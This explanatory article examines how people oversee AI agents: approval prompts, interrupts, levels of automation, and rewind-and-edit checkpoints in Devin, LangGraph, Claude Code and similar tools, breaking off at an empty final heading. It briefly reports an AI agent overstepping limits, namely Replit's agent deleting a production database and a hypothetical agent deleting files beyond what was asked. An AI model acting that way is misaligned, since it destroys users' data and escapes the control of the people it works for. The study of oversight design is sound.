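# Human involvement and automation in AI agent interfaces, including rewind and edit

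## Why is it hard to decide how much a person should be involved?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing an action and seeing the result. Agents write software, manage files, query databases and send email, and one request can set off dozens of actions before the user hears back. Developers of agent applications therefore have to decide how to divide control between the agent and the user. The user can approve actions before they run, interrupt the work, or review the results and send the agent back to an earlier point. All of this takes the user's time, but without it, mistakes get through. Engineers debated the same division of control in the 1970s and 1980s for undersea robots, aircraft and chemical plants, and much of what they learned applies to AI agents.

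### How an agent works

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, defines an agent in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) as a model that directs its own processes and tool use instead of following a fixed script. The software developer Simon Willison's shorter definition, from 2025, is that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Control is difficult without a script because nobody can read beforehand what the agent will do. Its third action, for example, depends on what the second one returned.

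Take a small company that sells monthly subscriptions. In March, 400 of its customers changed plans. A software update on 20 March introduced a bug, and the 60 customers who changed plans after that date paid for both the old plan and the new one. An employee asks an agent to fix the billing error and put things right with the customers. The agent then:

1. searches the company's code and reads the part that calculates charges;
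2. edits that code, so that a change of plan cancels the old charge;
3. runs the automated tests, which pass;
4. looks up the customers in the company's database and adds a credit to each account;
5. emails those customers to apologise and tell them about the credit.

Each step consists of one or more tool calls. A language model only produces text, so to act it writes a request that names a tool and gives the inputs, such as a file and the change to make in it. The software around the model, called the harness, runs the request and returns the result. Anthropic's documentation for its agent toolkit gives an example in which fixing three failing tests takes four passes through the loop. The model runs the tests, reads two files, edits one and tests again, then writes a reply with no tool call, which ends the loop.

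A model chooses its next action based on its context, which includes the instructions, the conversation and the results so far. The context grows with every step. When it nears its size limit, Claude Code replaces the older part with a summary, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation can get lost. If the employee began by writing that no email should go out without a check, that instruction could be lost.

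The environment is everything the agent's actions can change, which here means the code, the database and the customers' inboxes. The trace is the record of what the agent did and what each step returned. The context can stop matching the environment, because deleting a message from the conversation does not unsend an email.

### How an early error spreads

Suppose that at step 1 the agent misses the date of the update and concludes that all 400 customers who changed plans in March paid twice. This is false for 340 of them. The edit to the code is still correct, and the tests still pass because they check only the code, not the customer list. The agent then credits all 400 accounts at step 4 and sends 400 apologies at step 5, including 340 to people the company owes nothing. Steps 4 and 5 add no new mistake, but they follow from a false statement in the context, and nothing distinguishes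 that statement from the true ones around it.

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (2024) lists higher running costs and "the potential for compounding errors" as drawbacks of autonomy. The chance of an error grows with the number of steps. If each step independently had a 99% chance of being right, a run of 50 steps would finish without any error about 60% of the time. Real steps are not independent, which can help or hurt. A failing test often leads an agent to find and fix its own mistake, whereas a wrong belief about who paid twice leads to further errors.

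The error also takes more work to fix the later it is caught. Right after step 1, the employee could correct it with one sentence. After step 4, somebody has to reverse 340 credits, and after step 5 there are 340 people with a written promise of money.

### Before, during and after

A user can step in at three points in an agent's work. The first is before an action runs, when the user can review a plan or answer an approval prompt, a request to allow or deny one proposed action. According to Anthropic, a user in Claude Code's Plan Mode reads, edits and approves the whole plan before the agent changes anything.

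The user can interrupt Claude Code while it works by pressing Escape, which cancels the running tool call and leaves the agent waiting for instructions. The user can also type a correction without stopping the agent, and the model receives it as soon as the current tool calls finish.

Afterwards, the user can review the trace and the results, rewind to a checkpoint (a saved earlier state) and edit the instructions before the agent continues. In *UX for Agents, Part 2*, Harrison Chase (2024) argued that a user who sees a wrong choice at step 4 of 10 should be able to go back to that step and correct it. He gave the coding agent Devin as an example of an application that allowed this.

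Checking an agent's work earlier makes mistakes easier to repair but harder to notice, because there is less to see. A plan for the billing job might read "credit the affected customers", which any reasonable person would approve. An approval prompt at step 4 could show the actual database command, with a condition selecting everyone who changed plans in March. An employee who remembers the date of the update might spot the problem, but another would not. Once the agent has finished, anyone who expected about 60 credits can see that 400 is wrong, but the emails have already gone out.

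Discussions of these arrangements often distinguish a human "in the loop" from a human "on the loop". With a human in the loop, the agent waits for a person's decision before it continues, while with a human on the loop, it continues unless a person watching it steps in. The difference matters in practice when the person does nothing, because the work then stops in the first arrangement but goes ahead in the second.

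Both phrases were common in the debate over autonomous weapons well before people used them for language models. In its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch applied "in the loop" to robots that use force only on a human command and "on the loop" to robots whose operator can override them. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency now defines "on the loop" for AI agents in much the same way. In *The End of the Loop*, an article on the US Department of Defense, DiNapoli (2026) acknowledges that the terms are appealing but calls the picture they give simplified. Human Rights Watch had already counted some weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous because it judged the supervision too limited to matter. An employee who approves database commands without reading them raises the same doubt, because the 340 wrong credits go through even though the employee meets the definition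 of being in the loop.

### The cost on each side

Involving a person takes their time and attention. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes a developer who asks Claude Code to restructure an application's login code. The job can trigger dozens of approval prompts, each of which interrupts the developer's other work. Waiting for answers also delays the agent. If it stops at two o'clock to ask a question and the user answers at five, it loses three hours. Answering many prompts also leads to approval fatigue, a decline in attention, so asking more often may make each question less protective.

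Too little involvement, on the other hand, lets an agent's errors do damage because nobody stops them. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database, the live data of a running service. Wang and colleagues trace the incident to a configuration that gave the agent write access to production during a development task. Milder cases are probably far more common. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of a user who asks an agent to organise some files and finds that it has deleted what it took for duplicates and restructured the folders. This is overreach, an action that goes beyond what the user asked for or authorised, and it can happen even when the user means well and no attacker is involved.

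So a prompt is worthwhile when the action is likely enough to be wrong, the harm would be large enough, and the person has a fair chance of noticing the mistake. An application's designer rarely knows any of these in advance, and knowing the type of action is not enough to decide. Cursor, a maker of coding tools, observed in a 2026 description of its own review system that the same command can be harmless in one workflow and unacceptable in another. In the billing example, the command that adds credits is harmless on a test copy of the database but gives away money on the live one.

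The user cannot list every permission at the start, because new sub-goals turn up as the work proceeds. Some questions also cannot be answered from the code. For example, only a person at the company can say whether it wants to give all 400 customers a goodwill credit, and the agent has to recognise that it should ask.

Most products combine several mechanisms. Wang and colleagues examined 21 agent systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 asked for approval at runtime, 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, and 14 let them write rules. They conclude that no existing kind of mechanism combines a low burden on the user with strong protection. However, they rated burden and protection by qualitative judgement, so their analysis describes the trade-off but doesn't rule out that a better design could reduce it.

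### Levels of automation

Early automation researchers tried to decide how much a person should be involved by comparing the abilities of people and machines. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts published a list that credited people with better judgement and improvisation, and machines with greater speed and force. Such a list goes out of date as machines improve, and it gives little guidance on how people and machines should work together on one task.

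*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) approached the problem through underwater vehicles with mechanical arms. Divers were near their depth limits, and no robot could do the work alone. The compromise was supervisory control, in which a machine acts by itself for short periods under restricted conditions while a person monitors it from a distance and occasionally takes over or reprograms it. The operator of an experimental arm at MIT in those years could already interrupt it with a stop button, take it over by hand, or edit its stored list of commands by changing, inserting and deleting lines.

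From this work came ten levels of automation. The original table ran to three pages, and later writers usually print a condensed version along these lines:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person does the whole task |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
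| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it judges this necessary |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

An approval prompt sits at level 5, and a human on the loop somewhere around 6 or 7. Rewinding helps little much beyond level 7, because a user who never learns of an action has no reason to go back. One agent can also work at different levels for different actions. In Anthropic's applications, a user can let an agent read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation. The billing agent could likewise read code at level 7 and send email at level 5.

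Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* explains that the levels were a response to the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance on which level to choose, but according to the book, the original report was never meant to provide any. Another gap, more important for agents, is that level 5 assumes a person's approval is worth something.

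### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined how automation affects the human operator, using cases mostly from industrial process plants and some from flight decks. She observed that designers may regard the operator as unreliable and try to replace them, yet still leave them the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. The operator's remaining job is mainly to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

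Taking over requires skill, which fades without use, and a current picture of the process. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has only been monitoring and suddenly has to take over must act on minimal information, usually when something unusual has gone wrong.

Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge, citing vigilance research published in 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not reliably hold their attention either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

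Bainbridge's deeper objection is that the operator cannot verify the computer's decisions in real time, because the company installed it to decide faster than a person and weigh more factors. The operator can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable. Bainbridge called checking them "an impossible task". For a person to check them in detail, the computer would have to use methods and a pace that the person could follow, even if that made it less efficient. Checking also adds to the operator's work. She cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance got worse with computer assistance, because the operators made the decisions anyway and had to check the computer as well.

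The paper is a five-page argument based on other people's studies, and not all of it fits agents equally well. A coding agent can usually stop while someone works out what is wrong, but an aircraft in flight cannot, and Bainbridge favoured automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. Her point about working knowledge applies almost fully to agents. An employee who left the whole investigation to the agent has nothing to compare the figure of 400 credits with, whereas one who had traced the billing bug by hand would know that it dated from 20 March and would question the number.

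Plants and aircraft also lack the saved earlier states that much software has. To recover, Bainbridge's operators had to bring a disturbed process back under control while it was still running. The billing agent's user may be able to restore the code from before step 2, tell the agent about the update, and let it try again.

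## What did rewind and edit do in Devin, and what has changed since?

Devin is a coding agent that the company Cognition introduced in March 2024. It works on its own computer in the cloud, which has a command line, a code editor and a browser. The user can follow its steps on a web page. A week or two after Devin came out, Harrison Chase praised one of its features at AI Ascent, a conference run by the investment firm Sequoia. Chase heads LangChain, which makes software for building agents.

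In *What's next for AI agents ft. LangChain's Harrison Chase*, Chase said that nobody had yet found the right way for people to interact with agent applications. Agents still needed a human in the loop because they were not very reliable, but they did little useful work if the human was too involved, which he called a "weird balance". He liked that a user could rewind Devin to an earlier point and edit what it had done or the state it was in, so that its next decision would be better informed. He expected this to make agents more reliable and easier to steer.

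Unlike an approval prompt, a rewind takes the user's attention mainly when something has gone wrong. This helps only if the user notices the mistake and the agent's work can be undone. Chase offered no measurements, and said he had questions rather than answers on all his topics. He also had a stake in the idea, since LangChain was exploring the same function for its own software.

### Restoring a checkpoint

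According to Cognition's *Devin September '24 Product Update* (2024), the user moved along the timeline of a session (one conversation with Devin and the work that goes with it) and clicked an icon labelled "restore checkpoint". This returned both Devin's files and its memory to their state at that moment. Cognition presumably meant the context by "memory", since Devin would otherwise have remembered edits that no longer existed.

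Cognition called this one of its most requested features. Access to Devin was still by invitation in September, so few people could have used rewinding when Chase praised it in March. It may also have worked somewhat differently then.

Cognition named two uses. One was recovering from a mistake Devin made after good progress. Suppose Devin correctly changes the code that calculates a company's charges, then tidies up the rest of the billing code and breaks refunds. The user can restore the checkpoint from just after the good edit and add a hint, such as "leave the refund code alone". Cognition said that reverting and retrying with hints could be faster, and that a user who had lost patience could take over Devin's machine and finish the job by hand. Without a checkpoint, the user would have to ask Devin to undo its changes, which it could also get wrong, or start again and lose the good edit.

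The other use was testing a Playbook, which is a reusable prompt for a common task. The user could roll a session back, edit the Playbook and see whether Devin succeeded more reliably. The comparison is fair because both attempts start from the same place and differ only in the Playbook. But one attempt is not enough to judge the edit, because a language model can act differently each time. If Devin succeeded half the time with the old Playbook, it would have a 50% chance of succeeding on the next try even if the edit did nothing. The user would need to restore the checkpoint and rerun several times with each version. Unlike a hint, which helps only in the current session, a better Playbook helps in every later session that uses it.

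To rewind, a user first has to find the step that went wrong. The same update added a work log in which Devin graded each step green, orange or red and recorded how long it took. The log would help a user find a step that Devin had visibly struggled with, but it would help less with the billing agent's error, because an agent that has wrongly concluded that 400 customers paid twice has no basis for giving that step a low grade.

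### Three ways to correct a step

After going back, the user still has to decide what to change. In his August 2024 post, Chase listed three ways to correct an agent that called a tool incorrectly at step 4 of 10.

Suppose the billing agent's command at step 4, which credited all 400 customers instead of the 60 who had paid twice, ran on a test copy of the database. The employee resets the copy and goes back to step 4.

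The employee can replace the agent's tool call with a database command that selects only customers who changed plans after 20 March, and the agent carries on as if it had written this command itself. It does not see its mistake, because the wrong command is no longer in its context. This gives the employee exact control over step 4, but they have to know how to write a database command. The context also still contains the original error, the conclusion from step 1 that all 400 customers paid twice, so at step 5 the agent might email the 60 people it credited or all 400.

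The employee can instead tell the agent what to change: "Credit only the customers who changed plans after 20 March." The agent reads this with its first command still in its context and writes a new one. This is the only one of the three options in which the agent sees its own mistake. The employee needs no technical knowledge. The agent may also work out that its earlier conclusion was wrong and email the right people, but this isn't guaranteed.

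Finally, the employee can change the agent's instructions or state and rerun from step 4. They replace the statement that all 400 customers paid twice with "the update on 20 March caused the error, and 60 customers paid twice". The agent then writes the command again, with no record of having got it wrong. Because this corrects the agent's belief and not just the command, the emails at step 5 will probably be right as well. But the employee has to trace the error back to where it started, three steps before it became visible.

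Restoring a checkpoint in Devin and adding a hint was closest to this last method. After the rollback, Devin's memory held no record of the mistake unless the user's hint described it. Typing a correction into the chat without restoring a checkpoint is closer to the second method. Chase did not say whether agents do better when their mistakes stay in memory.

He presented these corrections as part of a move to agents that run in the background, where a user can have several working at once and does not mind if each takes longer. Such a user is "on the loop" and needs to be able to see every step, pause the work and give feedback. The background agent Chase was building still sometimes had to wait for him. It was an email assistant that answered simple messages itself and asked him about the rest over the messaging service Slack, for example whether he wanted to go to a conference. It then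 used his answer to write the reply.

### How LangGraph pauses and edits an agent

LangGraph, LangChain's library for building agents, lets developers offer these corrections by saving the agent's work, stopping the agent, letting somebody change the work and starting the agent again. The developer lays out the agent as a graph. Each node is a piece of work, such as calling the model or running a tool, and the connections determine which nodes can run next. At every step, LangGraph saves a checkpoint of the graph's state, which holds everything the agent needs to do its work.

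LangChain's *Making it easier to build human-in-the-loop agents with interrupt* (2024) introduced a function for the pause. LangChain modelled it on `input`, the standard Python command that prints a question and waits for someone to type an answer. The trouble with `input` is that the program has to keep running while it waits, and the question normally appears only in a command-line window. With `interrupt`, the billing agent would work like this:

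1. The model proposes the command that credits 400 accounts, and LangGraph saves the state.
2. The next node calls `interrupt` with the command and a question for the employee. LangGraph stores the question, marks the agent's thread of work as interrupted and stops.
3. The employee opens the application, reads the command and changes it to select 60 accounts.
4. The application passes the edited command back to LangGraph, which loads the checkpoint and continues. The node receives the employee's version as the answer to its question and runs it.

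Hours or months can pass between the second step and the third, and the agent can resume on a different machine. While the agent waits, it uses only storage space, so the developer does not have to keep a program running while an employee is away.

When the agent resumes in the fourth step, LangGraph reruns whatever the interrupted node did before the pause, but not the nodes before it, as LangChain explained. Suppose one node credits the 60 accounts and then calls `interrupt` to ask whether the apology email looks right. When the employee answers, the node starts over and credits all 60 accounts again. Putting the credits in a separate node avoids this.

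The employee in this example edited a proposed tool call, which is Chase's first kind of correction. For the second kind, the developer can return the employee's comment to the model and leave the rejected command in the state. For the third, the developer can let people edit the saved state. The developer can also let people approve or reject the action. LangChain also described agents that collect information from a person over several turns.

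LangGraph only supplies components, however, so users get only the controls that an application's developer builds. A pause protects only the actions that the developer puts it in front of. LangChain's announcement of `interrupt` cited Michele Catasta, the president of Replit, who had described human involvement as crucial to the design of Replit's agent, but that agent deleted a production database seven months later.

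### Planning and confidence in Devin

Cognition's *Devin 2.0* (2025), published in April, presented three new features, including interactive planning, which let users change Devin's plan before it started to work alone. Within seconds of receiving a task, Devin replied with the relevant files, its findings and a preliminary plan. Cognition argued that working out exactly what to do can take as much time as doing it.

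The planner had reached users a week earlier. In its release notes for 25 March, Cognition (2025) said that Devin by default waited 30 seconds for a response and then went ahead. Users who wanted more time could click "Wait for my approval" or change the default in the settings. The default was level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, at which the person has a limited time to veto. Thirty seconds is enough to notice that Devin has picked the wrong project, but hardly enough to read a plan and open the code it refers to. If a user gave Devin a task and went to a meeting, Devin would have started on the plan before the user saw it.

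Cognition's *Devin 2.1* (May 2025) replaced the timer with a rule based on the agent's confidence. Devin rated its confidence green, yellow or red at the start of a session, after making a plan and when answering questions about the code. If the rating was green, it went ahead and accepted feedback later. If the rating was yellow or red, it asked clarifying questions and waited for the user to approve the plan. The agent therefore moved between level 5 and level 7 depending on how well it expected to do.

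In support of the rule, Cognition reported that sessions with a green rating were twice as likely as those with a red one to end in a merged pull request. (A pull request is a proposed set of code changes, and merging it means accepting them into the main code.) The ratings are therefore informative, but Cognition didn't report the underlying rates. If 35% of red sessions ended in a merge, then 70% of green ones did, and 30% of the sessions that the new rule would let through without approval would still produce no merged code. A rating also can't flag a mistake that the agent hasn't detected. The billing agent had a simple and consistent explanation for the double charges, so it could well have rated its plan green.

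Cognition said at the same time that it would phase out the setting that controlled whether Devin proceeded automatically. Users who always wanted to approve the plan could tell Devin so, or save the preference in Knowledge, the collection of notes that Devin draws on in every session. A written preference is a weaker guarantee than a setting because it works only if the model follows it, whereas a setting can stop the agent from proceeding whatever the model does.

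### Testing, interruption and permissions

Cognition's *Introducing Devin 2.2* (February 2026) describes a release that moved some of the checking from the user to the agent. After opening a pull request, Devin offers to test the result on its own desktop. If the user agrees, it starts the application, clicks through it and sends back screen recordings. Devin also reviews its own code and fixes the problems it finds before the user opens the pull request. Cognition called the release a step towards making Devin "the most autonomous agent".

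A recording is quicker to check than code, and more people can understand it. But it shows only what Devin tested. In the billing case, it could show a customer changing plans and correctly receiving a single charge, without showing who had received a credit. In June 2026, Cognition (2026) made the request for permission to test optional by adding a preference to approve testing for all future sessions.

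Other changes in 2026 affected how users can interact with Devin while it is working. Since August, users have been able to open a side chat from any point in a session and ask questions without disturbing the main work. Since October, a new message from the user has interrupted Devin immediately but left long-running terminal commands going (Cognition, 2026). Users can also edit files on Devin's machine directly, and since 13 November Devin has received a list of the files they save, so it can take the changes into account. This provides part of what Chase admired, since a person can change the agent's working state and have it continue from there, although the user edits the current state rather than an earlier one.

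The newest controls apply to individual tools. Devin can connect to outside services, such as a customer database or a calendar, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving agents access to tools. On 12 November 2026, Cognition let users set each MCP tool to "Allow", "Needs approval" or "Block". Large organisations can restrict a tool to particular parts of the company. For the billing job, a manager could allow Devin to look up customers, require approval for credits and block the deletion of accounts. This is more precise than approving a whole plan, but if the credit tool were set to "Allow", Devin would not need approval whether it credited 60 customers or 400.

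Devin's command-line version works similarly. In its normal mode it reads files without asking, but needs approval to change them or run commands. According to Cognition, the user can allow an action once, for the session, for the project or always. Broader permissions mean fewer prompts later but are riskier, because the user may not realise how much they cover. Since 26 October the prompt has shown the exact rule the user is about to allow, for example `Exec(docker build)`.

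Cognition has also tried to make approval easier. Users can answer some requests from Slack or Microsoft Teams, and when Devin asks for several permissions of the same kind at once, they appear on one card. Until September 2026, Devin could sit idle after the user answered, resuming only when a timer ran out or another message arrived. It now resumes promptly.

### Can users still restore a checkpoint in Devin?

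Cognition's public documents do not establish whether Devin can still restore a session to an earlier checkpoint. The release notes from January 2025 to 16 November 2026 do not mention the function or its removal. Because release notes record changes, the function could have remained the same without appearing in them.

There is some reason to doubt that rewind and edit survived, because Cognition has since rebuilt much of Devin. In June 2025 it redesigned the session page to highlight what it called the key decision points: the task, the plan, the pull request and the summary. In September 2025 it released a preview of a new agent built around Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which at first lacked some of the old agent's functions. By 19 December all enterprise customers had moved to the new agent, and the old one had disappeared from their menu. Cognition did not mention checkpoints among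 the missing functions it listed in September, but it gave those only as examples.

Several current or recent functions look like a session rewind but do something else:

- In February 2025 Cognition let users step through Devin's past work with the arrow keys. This changes what the user is looking at and not the state of the work.
- Cognition's *How to Restore a Machine State to a Previous State*, a help article from August 2025, directs users to a version history in the settings, where they can select an older version of Devin's machine. It does not cover the memory of a session. Cognition has since retired its classic machine setup, so these instructions may be out of date.
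- A user can wake a sleeping session and continue it, but only from where it stopped. In October 2026 Cognition cut the period for doing this from 30 days to 14.
- A button added in June 2026 starts a new session with the first message of an old one. The user can correct the instructions, but Devin has to redo the work that went well.
- The "memory" that Devin gained in October 2026 consists of what it has learned about the user across sessions. The memory that rolled back in 2024 belonged to a single session.

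Rewinding has become more common since Chase's talk. Anthropic now offers it in Claude Code, and GitHub offers it in its command-line agent, Copilot CLI. For Devin's users, losing checkpoints would matter most in long sessions, where a late mistake can spoil hours of good work. It would matter less for the main code, because Devin normally proposes its changes in a pull request that the team can decline. Credits and emails sent through a connected tool get no such review, but restoring a checkpoint would not have undone them.

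## What does a rewind restore, and what does it leave behind?

A rewind can restore only what the application saved, which varies between applications. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts 12 agent systems by what they restore. LangGraph and similar libraries restore records such as the conversation and the agent's progress through the task. Many coding agents restore the project's files, often with the conversation. A few systems restore an entire machine, including its running programs. If the billing agent ran on LangGraph alone, a rewind could remove the record of its edit to the billing code from the context but leave the edit in the file.

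### How Claude Code makes a checkpoint

Claude Code restores files and conversation. As Anthropic describes it, the process works like this:

1. The user sends a prompt, and Claude Code creates a checkpoint.
2. Before the agent changes a file with one of its editing tools, Claude Code makes a backup of that file.
3. Claude Code saves the checkpoint with the conversation, so the user can still rewind after closing the session and resuming it.
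4. If the user restores the files, Claude Code deletes those that the agent has created since the checkpoint and returns those that it modified to their earlier content.

Claude Code keeps the backups for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session. By default, it deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved a backup. After that, a restore can fail with the message "No files were restored".

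Claude Code makes one checkpoint per prompt, so the user cannot return to a point in the middle of the agent's work. The employee started all five steps of the billing job with a single prompt, so a rewind would go back to before step 1. Chase's user, who wanted to return to step 4 of 10, could not do so in Claude Code. According to Salesforce's *Checkpoints*, the company's coding assistant Agentforce saves a checkpoint after every tool use. Kilo, another coding agent, takes a snapshot at every step but only lets the user go back to just before one of their own messages. With Claude Code or Kilo, the employee could create more points to return to by splitting the job into several prompts, but would have to be there to send them.

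### Copying files, projects or machines

Backing up only the files the agent edits takes little time and space, but it misses changes made in other ways. Conductor's *How we built checkpointing* gives an example. (Conductor is an application for running several coding agents on a Mac.) An agent installs a package, generates a migration (a script that changes a database's structure), writes some code and stages its changes, which marks them for inclusion in the next commit. The user then restores a checkpoint made from copies of edited files. The code goes back, but the migration remains, as does the new version of the lockfile, which lists the exact packages the project uses. The old changes also remain staged, so the user's next commit could include code they thought was gone.

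Conductor avoids this by using Git, the standard program for recording versions of a project. It could have made an ordinary commit for each checkpoint, but that would have cluttered the user's own history. Git's function for setting work aside was no better, because it either left out new files or briefly changed the files on disk. Conductor therefore does the following at the start and end of each turn:

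1. It records the current commit, the staged changes and all the files in the project folder, including new ones that the user has not added to Git. It uses a temporary staging area for this, so the user's own staged changes stay as they are.
2. It puts the identifiers of these three records into a commit.
3. It stores that commit under a private reference, outside the history of the user's branch.

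Agentforce and Cline, another coding agent, keep a separate "shadow" Git repository for the same purpose. These methods record changes made by shell commands as well as by editing tools.

Checkpoints can also undo too much. Conductor's include the user's own edits, so restoring one removes whatever the user has written since. If two agents work in the same folder, Conductor cannot undo one agent's changes without undoing the other's. Git-based snapshots can also miss files. Kilo's leave out files that Git is set to ignore, such as `.env`, which often holds passwords and settings. If an agent overwrites a setting there, reverting its work will not restore the old value.

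Neither file copies nor Git restore the state of programs that are already running. Suppose the agent breaks the refund code and the employee then starts a test copy of the billing application, which loads the broken code into memory. Restoring the file may not change the code in memory, so refunds could keep failing until somebody restarts the application, and the employee might conclude that the restore had not worked. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes the reverse problem, in which a program's memory is restored but its files are not, so the two may not match.

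A snapshot of the whole machine keeps files and memory consistent with each other. The cloud service E2B, for example, briefly pauses a machine and saves both. It restores them by starting a new machine from the snapshot, as Wu and colleagues describe. The original machine can keep running, so going back need not destroy the later work.

Such snapshots take longer. In tests by Dong and colleagues, E2B took an average of 1.07 seconds to save a machine and 0.42 seconds to restore it. A user who rewinds once would hardly notice, but saving after each of 50 actions would add almost a minute. Most of this work is unnecessary, since an average step changed 12% of the memory and only 0.005% of the files. Their own system, DeltaBox, saves only what has changed and took about 11 milliseconds to save and 2 to restore. They designed it for agents that try many solutions and backtrack automatically,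 which is far more demanding than a person's occasional rewind. Even a complete snapshot covers only the one machine, so restoring it leaves the customers' inboxes unchanged.

### Claude Code's rewind menu

A Claude Code user opens the rewind menu by typing `/rewind`, or by pressing Escape twice when the input box is empty. The menu lists the session's prompts. The user picks one and then chooses what to do.

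Suppose the employee has split the work on the billing code into three prompts. The first asked the agent to find the cause of the double charges, the second asked it to fix the code, and the third asked it to tidy up the rest of the file. As in the earlier Devin example, the fix works, but the tidying broke refunds. The employee selects the third prompt. The choices lead to these results:

| Choice | Billing code on disk | What the agent's context contains |
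|---|---|---|
| Restore code and conversation | Fixed, not tidied | The fix, and nothing about the tidying |
| Restore conversation | Fixed and tidied, refunds broken | The fix, and nothing about the tidying |
| Restore code | Fixed, not tidied | The fix and the tidying, as if both were still in the file |
| Summarize from here | Fixed and tidied, refunds broken | The fix in full, and a summary of the tidying |
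| Summarize up to here | Fixed and tidied, refunds broken | A summary of the first two prompts, and the tidying in full |

Only the first choice both undoes the tidying and leaves the agent with correct information about the file. Claude Code puts the text of the third prompt back into the input box, so the employee can add a hint about refunds and send it again. To keep the original conversation, the employee can branch the session and try the new approach in the copy.

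The two summaries free space in the context, for instance after a long debugging session, without undoing anything. The user can type instructions about what the summary should focus on. The full messages stay in the session's transcript, where the agent can still look up details.

### When only the code or the conversation goes back

If the employee restores only the conversation, the agent's context ends with a working fix, while the refund code on disk is broken. The agent has no record of changing that code, so if it were asked why refunds fail, it would have to investigate as if somebody else had made the change. Restoring only the conversation makes sense when the files are fine but the discussion has gone off course. Salesforce recommends its equivalent in Agentforce for trying different prompts while keeping the changes to the files.

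If the employee restores only the code, the agent's context still describes the tidied file, which no longer exists. The agent might say that refunds go through a function it wrote while tidying, even though the restore removed that function.

Claude Code catches part of this problem when the agent next edits the file. Its editing tool replaces one exact passage of text with another. According to Anthropic, if the file has changed since the agent last read it and the old passage is no longer there, the agent has to read the file again before editing. If the passage appears exactly once, the edit can go through, and the agent learns from the result that the file contains other changes. This protects the edits, but the agent can still answer a question or make a plan without opening the file.

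An experiment by Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, shows how often agents rely on what they have already read. The researchers gave agents 40 questions to answer from documents in a folder. They had first changed a fact in the documents, such as a date or a name. As soon as the agent read the altered sentence, the test software restored the original, and the researchers then graded the answer against the original documents. This is close to restoring code while keeping the conversation. They compared several ways of handling the change:

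| Correct answers out of 40 | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice of the change | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| An alert that the file had changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| A required look at the exact changes | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Outdated text corrected or removed from the context | 40 | 40 | 40 |

All three models answered all 40 questions correctly when the documents were unaltered, so the errors came from the outdated text rather than the difficulty of the questions.

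The alert helped mainly when it led the agent to open the file again. In GLM 5.2's runs, Liu and colleagues found 17 correct answers out of 18 when the agent reread a file after the alert, but only 6 out of 22 when it did not. An employee who restores only the code should therefore tell the agent to reread the file rather than just mention that it has changed. Showing the exact changes worked better than an alert but used 60% to 83% more tokens (the units of text that a model processes) than giving no notice.

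The last row of the table shows the researchers' own system, Concord, which either replaces outdated text in the context or removes it and makes the agent reread the file. It does not correct summaries or plans that the agent has already based on the old text. So if the employee had summarised the tidying before restoring the code, a system like Concord would leave the summary's description of the tidied file in place. The agents in this experiment could only search, read and answer. A coding agent that can run tests would probably notice more of these mismatches by itself.

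Some applications create a partial mismatch between files and conversation by design. Hermes, a general-purpose agent that Wu and colleagues examined, restores the selected version of the files but removes only the latest turn of the conversation. If a user returns to a version from five turns ago, four turns about later work would remain in the context. A fault can also cause a mismatch. A reply in *Chat Checkpoints don't revert code properly*, an undated thread on Cursor's forum, describes a known bug in which the chat appears to go back while the files stay modified. A user who trusts the chat would then keep working with code they meant to discard.

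### What Claude Code does not track

Anthropic lists several kinds of change that a rewind in Claude Code can miss:

- **Shell commands.** Claude Code does not track files that the agent changes by running a command, for example to move or delete them. There is an exception, which Anthropic gives in its guide for developers: if the agent has also changed the same file with an editing tool in the main conversation, a restore can undo the command's changes to it as well.
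- **Most edits by subagents.** A subagent is a second agent that the first one starts to handle part of a job. Its edits usually survive a rewind, even if it used the normal editing tools, and the user has to reverse them with Git. Edits by a skill (a reusable set of instructions) that runs as a subagent in the foreground do go back, but such skills run in the background by default.
- **Edits from outside the session.** Claude Code does not normally capture what the user changes by hand or what another session changes, unless it happens to be in a file that the agent also edited.
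- **Linked files.** Some files are links to content that is also available under another name, such as shared settings or packages installed by the tool pnpm. Claude Code leaves these as they are. Before version 2.1.216, a rewind would write to or delete files through such links.

The menu shows the options for restoring code only if there are tracked changes to undo. Suppose the employee asks the agent in a separate prompt to add the credits, and the agent does so with a shell command. If the employee then goes to rewind that prompt, the menu lets them restore only the conversation. This is accurate, but the employee might take it to mean that the prompt changed nothing. If they restore the conversation, the agent loses its record of the credits while the customers keep them, and it may well add them again if the employee repeats the request.

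### Replit, Conductor and Kiro

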